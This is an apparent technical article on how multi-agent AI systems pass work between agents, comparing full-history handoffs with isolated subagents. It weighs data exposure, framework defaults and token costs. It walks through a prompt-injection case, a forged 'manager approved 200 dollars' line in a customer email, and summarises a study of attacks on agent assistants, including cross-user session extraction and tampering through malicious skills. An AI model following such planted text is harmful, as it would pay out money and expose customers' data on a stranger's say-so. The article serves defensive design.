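# Shared State or Separate Invocations: Security Trade-offs in Passing Work Between AI Agents

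## How agents hand work to each other

A multi-agent system divides a job among several AI agents, each with its own instructions and tools. A shop might run one agent for order status and another for refunds. The usual reason for the split, given in Microsoft's *Agents as tools*, is that a model chooses better among a handful of tools than among dozens, and that instructions covering many roles dilute its focus. Work can pass between agents in two basic ways. The next agent can take over a record of everything so far, or one agent can call another with a short description of the task, leave it to work separately, and take back only an answer. The choice affects who sees customer data, how far a mistake or a malicious message can spread, and what the system costs to run.

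Programmers have faced the same choice for decades. Two cooperating programs can read and write the same region of memory (shared memory), or each can keep its memory private and send the other program copies of the data it needs (message passing). Shared memory avoids the copying, but it lets either program read or corrupt what the other has written. Message passing requires someone to decide what each message contains. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined a "protected subsystem" as procedures and data in their own domain, which outside programs can enter only at designated points. An agent that other agents can reach only through a task description loosely resembles a protected subsystem.

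### Agents, context and tool calls

The programmer Simon Willison long avoided the word "agent" because it had so many meanings. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text, but some of that text can be a tool call, a request in a fixed format to search a database, open a file or send a payment. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and produces its next step. This repeats until the job is done or the harness stops it.

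A model's context is the text it reads at each step. It contains the agent's instructions, the messages so far, and the earlier tool calls and their results. Nothing carries over from one step to the next unless the harness puts it in the context. So when a second agent joins the work, the only information it has about the job is what the harness places in its context and what it can fetch with its own tools.

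In a handoff, control moves to the next agent, which continues from shared state (a record that several agents can read, usually the full conversation history). The transfer is a tool call. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, for example, a model calls a tool named transfer_to_refund_agent, and the refund agent takes over the conversation and can see its full history. In a separate invocation, one agent sends another a brief (the task description), and the called agent works in its own context and returns only a result. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* tells designers to first ask which agent owns the final answer. The specialist talks to the user after a handoff, while the calling agent still does so after a separate invocation.

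### One refund, two designs

A support desk might have three agents. The intake agent reads customer emails, which anyone can send. The records agent reads the customer database. The payments agent can issue refunds of up to $200. A customer writes that the kettle from order 8812 arrived cracked and asks for her $45 back. She adds that she is sorry to write so late, but she has been in hospital.

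As a handoff chain, the desk looks like this:

```
email --> intake agent --> records agent --> payments agent --> reply
          reads:           reads:            reads:
          email            email             email
                           intake's steps    intake's steps


records agent's steps


database row
```

The harness starts the intake agent with its instructions and the email. The model identifies a refund request and calls the tool that transfers control to the records agent. The harness swaps in the records agent's instructions and tools but keeps the history, so the records agent receives the original email word for word, including the mention of the hospital, and anything the intake agent wrote. It looks up the order, which adds a database row with the customer's name, address and past purchases to the history. A second transfer brings in the payments agent, whose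 context now holds the email, both earlier agents' steps and the whole row, although it needs only an order number and an amount. The payments agent issues the refund and answers the customer itself.

The other design needs a fourth agent, a coordinator, which calls the three in turn:

```
                       coordinator --> reply
                       /    |    \
                   /        |        \          down: a brief
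               /            |            \      up:   a result
        intake agent  records agent  payments agent
              |             |               |
            email   customer database    refunds
```

The coordinator starts when it is notified that message 317 has arrived. It asks the intake agent to read the message and report the order number, the problem and the request. The intake agent replies in one line that the kettle in order 8812 arrived cracked and the customer wants 45 dollars back. Next the coordinator asks the records agent whether order 8812 exists, what the customer paid and whether she has already had a refund. The records agent reads the order's row in its own context and returns those three facts. The coordinator then sends the payments agent a single sentence, "refund 45 dollars on order 8812", and gets back a confirmation number. Finally, the coordinator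 writes the reply to the customer.

Microsoft illustrates the same pattern with a business trip. The outer agent asks a travel agent to book a flight to Paris and gets back a flight number and a price of 450 dollars. It copies both into the brief for an expense agent, which never sees the user's original message. Passing only copied details keeps the agents separate, but the coordinator can leave out something the next agent needs. If the coordinator at the support desk omits the order number, the payments agent has no email to check for it. The coordinator itself has little isolation, because every result enters its context. If the intake agent mentions the hospital stay in its summary, the coordinator sees it too.

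### The range between the two

Some real systems fall between these two designs. Designers can trim a history before passing it on, or copy all of it into a call that returns only a result. The table below compares five arrangements by what the payments agent reads when it starts work.

| Design | What the payments agent reads at the start | What the previous agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff with full history | The email, all earlier steps, the database row | Nothing; the payments agent takes over |
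| Handoff with filtered history | The same, minus what a filter removes | Nothing; the payments agent takes over |
| Forked subagent | Everything the caller has read, plus a brief | A result |
| Isolated subagent | A brief | A result |
| Remote agent | A brief, on a system that someone else may run | Its replies |

A filter is a small function that receives the history and returns a new version of it. OpenAI supplies one that removes all tool calls. At the support desk, that filter would remove the database row if the row arrived as the output of a tool call. It would keep the email, which is a message, and any message in which the records agent had repeated the customer's address, because filtering by entry type doesn't check whether a message contains private information.

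The forked subagent is the least obvious of the five, because the word "subagent" suggests an agent that starts with only a short brief. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes the version built for LangChain, a company that makes software for running agents. Subagents that started with nothing were repeating work, such as reading files the caller had already read. When the caller forks, the harness copies its entire state, including the conversation history, into the new agent. It removes the tool call that started the fork and turns that call's task description into a user message, with a fixed preamble that explains the new agent's role. The fork then works on its own and returns only its final message, which keeps the caller's context short but withholds nothing from the fork. At the support desk, a forked payments agent would read as much about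 the customer as one at the end of a handoff chain, assuming the caller had read the email and the row.

Like an isolated subagent, which starts from the brief alone, a remote agent works from what the caller sends, but the caller's side can't see its internal workings. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for this arrangement. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the goal that agents can exchange information without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* likewise describes agents that share no memory, tools or context. This separation stops the remote agent from browsing the support desk's history, but it also stops the support desk from checking what the remote agent does with a brief. When the agent runs inside the same system, the calling model also sees only the result, but the developers can record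 and inspect every step.

Handoffs and subagents also differ on the next call, which the table does not cover. As LangChain's *Multi-agent* explains, a specialist that has taken over by handoff is still active when the user writes again, while subagents start fresh each time. Starting fresh is a design choice, though. In Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a subagent keeps everything from its previous turns, and the caller can send it a follow-up. Such a subagent is still separate from the caller's history, but a payments agent of this kind could have Monday's customer's details in its context when it handles Tuesday's customer.

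Agents can also share a record other than a conversation. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a shared-state pattern in which agents read and write a common database, file system or document without a coordinator. Each agent has its own context but can see the others' findings as soon as they are written to the store. Anthropic notes that production systems often mix patterns, for instance by using a coordinator for the overall job and a shared store for one part of it. A reviewer who checks only whether a system uses handoffs or subagents could therefore miss the shared store.

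### Isolated from what?

Agents can share context, files, credentials (the keys, tokens and passwords that let their holder act on another system) and persistent memory (stored text that agents read again in later tasks). A designer can share or separate each of these independently. In Anthropic's orchestration service, for example, each agent has its own conversation history, but all of them share one sandbox (the closed-off environment in which they run programs), one filesystem and one set of stored credentials. These agents are accurately described as "context-isolated", but calling them just "isolated" would be misleading.

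A fork can also have restricted permissions. Bengre and Curme describe an agent that picks out decisions and preferences worth remembering. It has to be a fork because it works on the conversation itself, but its configuration restricts which files it can touch. A fresh context can still contain old text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, most subagents load the project's standing instruction files, known as CLAUDE.md, when they start. Anyone who can write to those files can therefore add text to those subagents' contexts, however short the brief.

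Suppose the support desk's coordinator sends the payments agent its one sentence, as in the second diagram, but the records agent saves its query output to a working folder that all the agents can open. The payments agent starts with a clean context, but it can still read the customer's address from that folder. If the database password is in an environment that every agent can reach, the payments agent doesn't even need the file. A claim that an agent is isolated is therefore worth checking only if it specifies whether the agent's context, files, credentials or memory are isolated. Even an agent that shares none of these is not completely isolated in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 sense, which requires that no information or control flow between compartments. Agents that work together cannot meet that definition, because they have to exchange briefs and results.

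### Three ideas from computer security

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted for a computer security course in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). They gave two main reasons for this. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. The payments agent's 200-dollar ceiling is an example. Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something and someone soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions silently lets something through. The same distinction separates a filtered history, which works by exclusion, from a brief, which works by permission. The analogy is imperfect, since a language model that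 lacks a fact may guess at it instead of stopping.

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy blamed the fact that the compiler acted with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to keep the two apart. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it, so that the user could pass along only access that the user already had. The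 payments agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it holds the company's authority to pay and acts on requests that began with a stranger.

**Prompt injection.** Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Hardy's user needed a file name, but a sentence can be enough to misdirect a language model. Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Prompt injection works because instructions and material arrive in the same stream of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell them apart. Suppose the email about the kettle ends with a line stating that a manager has approved 200 dollars for this account. In the handoff chain, the payments agent reads that line exactly as the sender wrote it. With a coordinator,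 the line reaches the payments agent only if the intake agent's result and then the coordinator's brief include it, quoted or paraphrased. These extra steps make the attack harder, but a summary reading "customer wants refund, 200 dollars approved" would be as effective as the original line.

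## What the next agent receives in current frameworks

How far a line like that spreads depends on the software that passes it along. Most teams get this software from an agent framework, a library or hosted service that supplies the harness, including the code that moves text between agents. Every framework has a default for what the next agent receives, which applies even if the team never looks it up.

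To list what the receiving agent gets, a reviewer can start with the request that the harness sends to the model for that agent's first step, since the model reads nothing else at that point. At the support desk, the reviewer would log the payments agent's first request and mark every item that a refund doesn't need. The reviewer would then list what the agent could fetch later, such as files in a working folder or rows that its tools can query, and data that only its tools' code can reach, such as a database password. The reviewer also has to check what the agent can write, because an agent that can write to a shared record can change what other agents read. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating models, an agent that takes over by handoff can see the conversation history and append messages to it.

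### OpenAI's Agents SDK

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's library for building agents inside a developer's own program. By default, a handoff passes the entire conversation history, and OpenAI documents the same default for the JavaScript version. A developer can change this by attaching an input filter to one handoff or to the whole run (everything the agents do between a user's message and the final answer). If both filters exist, the one on the handoff replaces the run-wide one. For example, if a team removes addresses with a run-wide filter and a colleague later gives the payments handoff its own filter just to drop old messages, that handoff will pass addresses again.

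The model can also fill in a small form when it hands off. In an example from OpenAI, a triage agent supplies the reason "duplicate_charge" and the priority "high". The form goes to a function in the developer's code and doesn't replace the history, which the receiving agent still reads in full. A payments handoff with fields for order number and amount therefore doesn't limit the receiving agent to those two details.

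Another setting, nested history, combines the earlier conversation into a single message. The default function in OpenAI's code builds this message mechanically from the transcript, without using a model to choose what to leave out, although OpenAI calls the result a summary. A developer who wants a shorter or cleaner version has to supply their own function. The message also has the assistant role, so the customer's email would reach the payments agent inside text attributed to an assistant.

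Defaults change between versions. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, nested history became the default in version 0.6.0 and optional again in 0.7.0. The built-in filter that removes tool calls left in entries from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data, until version 0.13.0 fixed the fault. On an older version, the filter might have let through a database row that the records agent fetched through MCP. OpenAI released version 0.26.0 on 24 November 2026. A review should therefore record the installed version along with the settings.

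Filtering an item out of the next agent's context doesn't necessarily delete it. The SDK lets a filter trim the model's input while the saved session keeps the full items, as happens with nested history. If the application loads the saved session when the customer writes again, the removed items may return to the agent's context. If the application displays text as the agents produce it, it will have shown the earlier items before the filter runs.

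The SDK's automatic checks also have a gap at the handoff. Input guardrails, which screen incoming text, apply only to the first agent in a handoff chain, and output guardrails apply only to the agent that produces the final answer. An input guardrail on the intake agent would screen the customer's email, but the same guardrail on the payments agent would never run because that agent always comes later in the chain. OpenAI recommends separate guardrails on tools for checks in the middle of a run.

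For a separate invocation, the developer wraps an agent as a tool. The calling agent fills in the tool's parameters, and the wrapped agent doesn't receive the conversation. Both agents' code can still reach one object. OpenAI's *Context management* distinguishes the text the model reads from this "local context" object, which holds things like the user's name, a logger or a component that fetches data. The SDK passes the object to every tool function and never sends it to the model, so it is a good place for a customer number that only the tools need.

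A later edition of *Context management* adds that an agent called as a tool shares this object with its caller by default. It also shares the caller's record of which tool calls a person has approved. If the records agent's lookup tool stores the customer's row in the object, the payments agent still starts with a one-sentence brief, but its tools can read her address. If one of those tools includes the address in its output, the payments agent's model reads it too. OpenAI advises against keeping secrets in the object when the application saves a run's state, as it might while a refund waits for a manager's approval.

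### State objects and forks

LangGraph, a lower-level library from LangChain, normally passes work through shared state. Each agent is a step in a graph that receives a state object and returns changes to it. The message history is usually one of several fields in that object. To narrow what an agent receives, the designer gives it its own smaller state and writes a function that copies selected fields in and the answer back out. LangGraph can also save the state after each step as a checkpoint, so that a run can pause or recover from a crash. Earlier checkpoints remain as new ones are added, so if the records agent removes the customer's address from the state, the earlier checkpoints still contain it.

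Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a similar state object, attached to a session. In its 2025 releases, an agent that took over by transfer read the conversation history unless the developer set an option called include_contents to "none". An agent wrapped as a tool returned only its answer, but it started with a copy of the caller's session state. ADK copied any changes back, so a separate invocation could still write to shared state. A field whose name started with "user:" carried over to the same user's later sessions, and one starting with "app:" was common to all users. At the support desk, mistakenly storing a customer's address in an "app:" field would make it available in every other customer's session.

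LangChain's deepagents harness has a mode setting for each subagent. The default is "isolated", and "fork" copies the caller's whole state. A forked subagent's prompt matches the caller's up to the task description at the end, so the model provider can reuse its earlier processing of the shared text and charge less for it.

Bengre and Curme recommend a fork for a worker that builds on the caller's investigation, such as a programmer agent that fixes a diagnosed fault. They recommend isolation for a reviewer, which might otherwise adopt the caller's assumptions, and for a question that makes sense by itself. "Refund 45 dollars on order 8812" makes sense by itself, so by their reasoning the payments agent should start isolated.

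The file restrictions on the forked memory agent apply only to what it does after the fork. It may not write to any path, and one rule explicitly allows it to read a file called AGENTS.md and a folder of documents. The rules don't remove anything from the conversation it inherits, so if the caller had opened a restricted file, the fork would still have the contents.

A single product can have more than one default. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, normally starts subagents without the caller's transcript. Forking, which gives the subagent a copy of that transcript, is optional. Subagents attached to a chat thread fork by default because they branch off the current conversation. A reviewer who tested only ordinary subagents would wrongly conclude that thread-attached ones also start without the transcript.

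### Subagents that share files and tools

Subagents in Claude Code start without the conversation history and return only their results, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains. Each can have its own permissions, so a research subagent might only read files while another edits them. The designer can define a reusable subagent, with its own instructions and tools, in a text file. Subagents can't exchange messages, so whatever one learns reaches the next through the main conversation or files. Anthropic advises against letting two subagents edit the same file at once. For work that needs direct discussion, Claude Code has agent teams, whose members run in separate sessions and can message each other. Text can then pass between members without entering the main conversation, which gives a team more channels to list than a group of subagents.

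Claude Code may also fork, which gives the subagent the full parent context. According to *How Subagents Work*, an unofficial set of notes, a build with a certain feature switched on forks whenever the model calls for a subagent without naming its type. The notes aren't authoritative, but naming the type in every call and checking the first request is an easy precaution.

OpenAI has two hosted services for subagents, and they differ in who controls what is passed to a subagent. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the first, a multi-agent feature in its Responses API, to 9 July. The calling model sets how much of its history to pass through a parameter called fork_turns, which is set to "all" in OpenAI's sample call. A developer can add written guidance on when to delegate, but the model still chooses the amount of history during the run, so it could send the payments agent one sentence in one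 run and the entire conversation in another.

Every agent in this service has the same tools, and any of them can list the others, along with the last task each one received. The intake agent, which reads email from strangers, could look up the latest instruction to the payments agent. Messages between agents reach the developer's program encrypted, so the developer can see that a brief was sent but can't read it there. This is a serious drawback for a team that wants to check its briefs.

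The second service, OpenAI's Agents API, entered public beta on 10 September 2026. Each subagent has its own context and history, and the developer can retrieve the history afterwards. But the main agent and all its subagents share one filesystem, and subagents inherit the main agent's MCP tools and their credentials. If the support desk ran its three specialists this way and reached both the customer database and the refund system through MCP, the intake agent would have access to both. Only function tools, which the developer's own program runs, stay with the main agent. A developer can leave out the filesystem by creating a session with no environment. The result is much like Anthropic's orchestration service.

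### Remote agents and the Microsoft comparison

By default, a remote agent called over A2A receives only a message. The message has one or more parts, each holding text, a file or structured data. It also carries a conversation identifier, which the remote agent issues on first contact and the caller sends back on later turns. The remote agent may use this identifier to look up its own history of the conversation, so the caller can't assume that the agent has no memory of earlier messages.

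Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026) describes how an engineering team in the company's ISE group decided where to store conversation history for a coordinator and several specialist agents that different teams owned and updated on their own schedules. The engineering team compared a shared store, history embedded in each message, and a separate store for each specialist.

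With a shared store, the coordinator sends only the question and the conversation identifier, and the specialist looks up the rest. Messages stay short, conversations can be any length, and there is one copy of the record. But every specialist, even one run by another organisation, needs a network connection to the store and credentials for it. The access rules apply to the store rather than to particular facts in a conversation, so a payments agent could read about the customer's hospital stay and, unless the store checked each conversation separately, about other customers too.

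The team chose to embed the history in its messages to specialists. Its coordinator reads the store, summarises the conversation after every ten turns, and puts the summary into the message with any other details the specialist needs. The specialists hold no credentials for the store and keep no history. The coordinator can include sensitive details for one specialist and leave them out for another. Microsoft acknowledges that each summary can lose facts or introduce errors, and that the messages grow. The team rejected separate stores early because each specialist would need its own storage and their versions of the conversation could become inconsistent.

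Microsoft's sample message shows how embedding can go wrong. The user asks to hear more about "option 4" in a search for laptops. The coordinator sends the question with four earlier messages, the user's location, region and postal code, and the search results. The results contain only two items, so a specialist that received this message could not identify option 4. The sample was presumably shortened for print, but a real coordinator could also leave out information the specialist needs and include personal data it does not need.

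The comparison is a design judgement from one project, and Microsoft reports no measurements of leaks, cost or quality. Microsoft recommends a shared store when the specialists are trusted internal services that already have access, or when conversations are too long to summarise. The argument that applies best to other systems is that stored history is easier to add later than to remove. A specialist that starts without it can add it without changes to the coordinator, but removing it means rebuilding the coordinator to send context it never had to send.

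| Arrangement | What the next agent gets by default | What changes this | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK, handoff | Full history | Input filter or nested history | Local context object |
| Agents SDK, agent as a tool | The tool's input | The parameters the developer defines | Local context object and approvals |
| LangGraph | The shared state | A smaller state and a copying function | Fields that both states include |
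| deepagents | Task description | "fork" mode | Files its permissions allow |
| Google ADK (2025), transfer | Conversation history | include_contents | Session state |
| Claude Code subagent | Task and standing instructions | Forking, where available | Project files its permissions allow |
| OpenAI Responses API | What the calling model passes | fork_turns, which the model sets | All tools |
| OpenAI Agents API | Its task, in its own context | The main agent's follow-up messages | Filesystem, MCP tools and their credentials |
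| A2A remote agent | The message | The parts the caller includes | Conversation identifier |

### Folders, processes, logs and caches

Agents that exchange no text can still share data through the machine they run on. The most obvious route is a shared working folder. Environment variables are a less visible one. These are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts, and developers often put keys and passwords in them. A program normally passes copies to every program it launches. If the records agent can run shell commands from the same program that holds the payment key, it can print the key with one command. Running the agents in separate processes may not prevent this, because on Linux a process can usually read the environment of another that runs under the same user account.

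Logs often hold everything the designer deliberately kept out of the briefs, since developers want a full record of each step. A model provider can also cache the processed form of a prompt's opening, so that the next request with the same opening costs less. In May 2026 OpenAI made 24 hours the default cache retention period for organisations without a zero-data-retention arrangement. Other agents can't read this cache, but a customer's details may remain there after her refund is complete.

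Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined these layers in four open-source assistants. OpenClaw is the original, IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot is a deliberately small version, and NemoClaw is a wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. All four can use "skills", which are third-party packages of instructions that sometimes include programs. The researchers ran each assistant in its own virtual machine, which they reset to the same state before every attack. They monitored file and network activity from within the operating system so they didn't have to trust the assistant's account of what it had done.

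In the four assistants, tools that ran one after another all left their output in the same model context, where it could influence every later step. An operating system, by contrast, keeps the memory of programs in a chain separate. The researchers found no deliberate policy in any of the assistants for isolating one task from another.

They then tried sixteen attacks, counting an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All sixteen succeeded against OpenClaw and seven against IronClaw. In all four assistants, one user could extract another user's session by sending messages to the assistant. In three, a user could also tamper with another user's data. In OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, a malicious skill could read another skill's private log file and write to the assistant's memory. Neither attack was applicable to IronClaw. Attackers could alter the log files in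 every assistant except Nanobot, which could mislead anyone using them to reconstruct an incident.

Attacks on environment variables and stored credentials worked only on OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. NemoClaw blocked both, but all five attacks on isolation between users, skills and memory succeeded against it. Its sandbox surrounds the whole assistant, so it protects the host computer but doesn't separate the users, skills and memory inside from one another. A support desk that put all its agents in a single container would have the same weakness.

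Pirch and colleagues used the recommended default settings, so a careful administrator might make the systems more secure. One success in three attempts shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. Most tests used one open-weight model. When the researchers repeated them on IronClaw with two other models, most of the attacks still worked, although they could not extract another user's session with GPT-5.5 within their budget. They tested separation between users, skills and tools, but not between agents that send each other briefs. The result about users applies most directly to the support desk, where many strangers write to one system. The study applies only by analogy to the boundary between the records agent and the payments agent.

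OpenClaw's separate transcripts for subagents are consistent with these findings, because a subagent can start with an empty context and still have tools that can open a folder containing every user's session logs. The researchers propose giving each tool call a defined input and output and a context with only the data it needs, in effect a separate invocation for every tool. They also propose a separate session cache and workspace for each user. The support desk would need both measures, because a brief keeps one customer's details from the payments agent but doesn't separate two customers whose files are in the same folder.

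### What crosses at the support desk

The table below applies the method to the kettle refund. It assumes the handoff chain uses full history and the coordinator calls isolated agents. In both designs, all the agents run in one program on one machine and can run commands there. The records agent saves its query output to the common working folder, the payment key is in an environment variable, and the shop keeps its conversations and logs. The designs differ in the rows about the conversation but are identical from the working folder down, where a designer who wants separation has to build it in either design.

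| Item | Design | Who can read it | Who can write it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of the email | Handoff chain | All three agents | The customer | Until the shop deletes the saved conversation |
| | Coordinator | Intake agent | The customer | In the agent's context, until its call ends; the mailbox keeps the original |
| Agents' steps | Handoff chain | The agent itself and every later agent | Each agent in turn | Until the shop deletes the saved conversation |
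| | Coordinator | Only the agent that took them | The same agent | Until its call ends, apart from logs |
| Briefs and results | Handoff chain | None exist; the history does their work | | |
| | Coordinator | Coordinator reads all results; each agent reads its own brief | Coordinator writes briefs; called agents write results | Until the shop deletes the coordinator's saved conversation |
| Database row in an agent's context | Handoff chain | Records and payments agents | Records agent's lookup tool | Until the shop deletes the saved conversation |
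| | Coordinator | Records agent; the coordinator gets three facts from it | Records agent's lookup tool | Until the records agent's call ends |
| Query output in the working folder | Both | Every agent | Every agent | Until someone deletes the file |
| Local context object | Both | Every agent's tool code | Every agent's tool code | Until the run ends, or longer if the shop saves the run's state |
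| Payment key in an environment variable | Both | Every agent's tool code and commands | The operator, and code in the running program | Until the program stops; the key itself works until someone revokes it |
| Log files | Both | Staff, and any agent that can open the folder | The harness, and any agent with write access to the folder | Until the shop deletes them |
| Model provider's prompt cache | Both | No agent can open it as text | The provider | As long as the provider's retention setting, for example 24 hours |

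## What each design costs in tokens and time

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. Input tokens (text sent to the model) and output tokens (text it generates) have separate prices. Nothing carries over between steps, so the harness resends the agent's whole context with every call to the model. The owner of an agent that takes five steps therefore pays for its instructions five times.

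*Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts the text that agents pass to each other separately from everything the model reads in every call. The bill tracks the second count. Removing a message between two agents but lengthening the other agents' prompts therefore lowers the first count while raising the bill.

### A formula for each design

In a handoff chain, every call rereads a history that grows as the agents work. The total input is:

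```
handoff chain = N × (S + H)  +  g × N × (N − 1) / 2
```

With separate invocations, the specialists read only briefs, their own steps and whatever facts they have to gather again, but the coordinator makes calls of its own:

```
specialists = N × (S + B + F)  +  g × N × (k − 1) / 2
coordinator = C × (S + H)  +  d × C × (C − 1) / 2
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | History when the specialists start | 30,000 tokens |
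| S | Each agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and tool definitions | 1,000 tokens |
| k | Calls per specialist | 5 |
| N | Calls by all specialists together | 15 |
| g | Tokens each specialist call adds | 1,000 |
| B | Brief | 1,000 tokens |
| F | Facts a specialist has to gather again | 0 at first |
| C | Coordinator's calls | 4 |
| d | Tokens each finished invocation adds to the coordinator's history | 500 |

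The example values are for a harder case than the kettle. A customer has argued with the shop for weeks about several orders, and the record has reached 30,000 tokens by the time the three specialists start work.

In the handoff chain, fifteen calls each read at least 31,000 tokens, for a subtotal of 465,000. Rereading what earlier calls added takes another 105,000, because fourteen calls reread the first call's additions, thirteen reread the second's, and so on. The total is 570,000 input tokens.

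With separate invocations, the specialists read 60,000 tokens and the coordinator reads 127,000, for a total of 187,000. The coordinator accounts for two thirds of the total because it still holds the long history. This calculation adds only the 500-token result to the coordinator's history. In Claude Code, both the call and its result join the caller's conversation, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, so the coordinator also rereads its own briefs. That raises d from 500 to 1,500 and the total to 193,000.

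If each specialist needs 10,000 tokens of facts from the old conversation in every call, the total rises to 337,000 tokens. The two designs break even when F reaches about 25,500, so separate invocations use more tokens only when every specialist needs more than about 85% of the history. Gathering facts can also take extra calls, which raises k and lowers the break-even point.

The saving shrinks quickly in short jobs. With a 500-token history, two calls per specialist, 300 tokens added per call, and briefs and results of 100 tokens each, the handoff chain reads 13,500 tokens and separate invocations read 14,100. The kettle refund is about this size. A shop that handles mostly short emails should choose between the designs for other reasons.

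### LangChain's three scenarios

LangChain compares its patterns by counting calls in three small scenarios. The counts illustrate how the patterns work, but LangChain reports no measured runs to support them.

| Request | Subagents | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy coffee" | 4 calls | 3 calls |
| "Buy coffee", then "Buy coffee again" | 8 calls | 5 calls |
| Compare three programming languages | 5 calls, about 9,000 tokens | 7 or more calls, 14,000 or more tokens |

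Subagents need one more call than a handoff to order a single coffee because the result has to return through the main agent. The gap grows to two calls on the repeat order. After a handoff, the coffee agent is still active, so it places the second order in one call and answers in another, while the subagent design repeats all four calls.

The language comparison reverses the result. Each language comes with about 2,000 tokens of documentation. Each subagent reads only the documentation for its own language, and all three can work at once. The handoff chain handles the languages one at a time and keeps the earlier material in context.

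LangChain also covers a pattern called skills, in which a single agent loads extra instructions when it needs them. Skills take three calls and about 15,000 tokens for the language comparison. LangChain claims that subagents process "67% fewer" tokens than skills, but the 9,000 tokens subagents use are only 40% fewer than 15,000. It is skills that use 67% more tokens than subagents.

### Prompt caching

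These totals are based on the same price for every input token, which is rarely accurate now because providers charge less for a cached prefix (a prompt opening that they have already processed).

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the same rates for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol. Per million tokens, ordinary input cost $2 and output cost $10. Writing a prefix to the cache for the shortest lifetime cost $2.50, and reading it back cost $0.10, one-twentieth of the price of ordinary input.

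The provider can reuse cached text only if the new request matches it exactly from the start. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the order as tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages, and a change at any level makes the cached copy of everything after it unusable. A typical handoff replaces the tools and the system prompt, so the provider has to process the 30,000 tokens of history again even though they haven't changed. *Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes the general problem, in which the system may process the same context once per agent if several agents read it independently.

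A forked subagent can still read the caller's cache, because its prompt begins with an exact copy of the caller's. An isolated subagent's first request can't use that cache, but in the example the model has only 2,000 tokens to process.

The table below shows what the input in the worked example costs at the November rates, assuming the cache is empty at the start, each call follows soon after the last, and every reusable prefix produces a cache hit.

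| Design | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff chain, new prompt and tools at each handoff | 570,000 | 114.0 cents | 34.5 cents |
| Handoff chain, same prompt and tools throughout | 570,000 | 114.0 cents | 16.5 cents |
| Forked subagents | 644,500 | 128.9 cents | 17.8 cents |
| Isolated subagents | 187,000 | 37.4 cents | 14.0 cents |
| Isolated subagents, each with 10,000 tokens of facts | 337,000 | 67.4 cents | 22.7 cents |

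Forks read the most tokens but cost about half as much as a handoff chain that loses its cache. They also cost less than isolated subagents that each have to gather 10,000 tokens of facts, because new facts are charged at the cache-write price, while a fork gets the caller's history at the read price. The break-even value of F falls from 25,500 tokens to about 2,900 against a handoff chain with a stable prefix, but barely changes, at about 23,600, against a chain that loses its cache at each handoff.

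The table leaves out the cost of output tokens. Separate invocations need extra output because the coordinator has to write three 1,000-token briefs, which adds 3 cents. That brings isolated subagents to 17 cents, slightly more than the cheapest handoff chain. Once caching works well, these designs are too close in price to choose between them on cost.

Bengre and Curme warn against forking several research agents in parallel, since each would carry a copy of the caller's history that it doesn't need. At these prices, a cached copy of 31,000 tokens costs about a third of a cent per call. Cost is therefore a weak reason to avoid the duplication, but each copy still exposes the history to another agent.

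### Keeping the prefix, and what that does to tools

To get the cheaper handoff chain, a designer has to give all the agents the same system prompt and tool list, and put each agent's role in a message at the end of the history. Claude Code does this for its planning mode, keeping every tool in the request and adding a message that tells the model not to edit files. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* explains that swapping in a read-only set of tools when planning starts would be the intuitive design, but would lose the cache.

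This works against least privilege, because the support desk's intake agent would receive the definition of the refund tool. Telling the model not to use the tool gives little protection against an email that asks it to, so the restriction needs to be in code. OpenAI's allowed_tools setting limits which tools the model can call without changing the tool list. With Anthropic's models, changing the comparable tool_choice setting loses the cached messages, so it is cheaper for the harness to refuse the call when the model attempts it. Either way, the intake agent can still read the refund tool's name and how it works.

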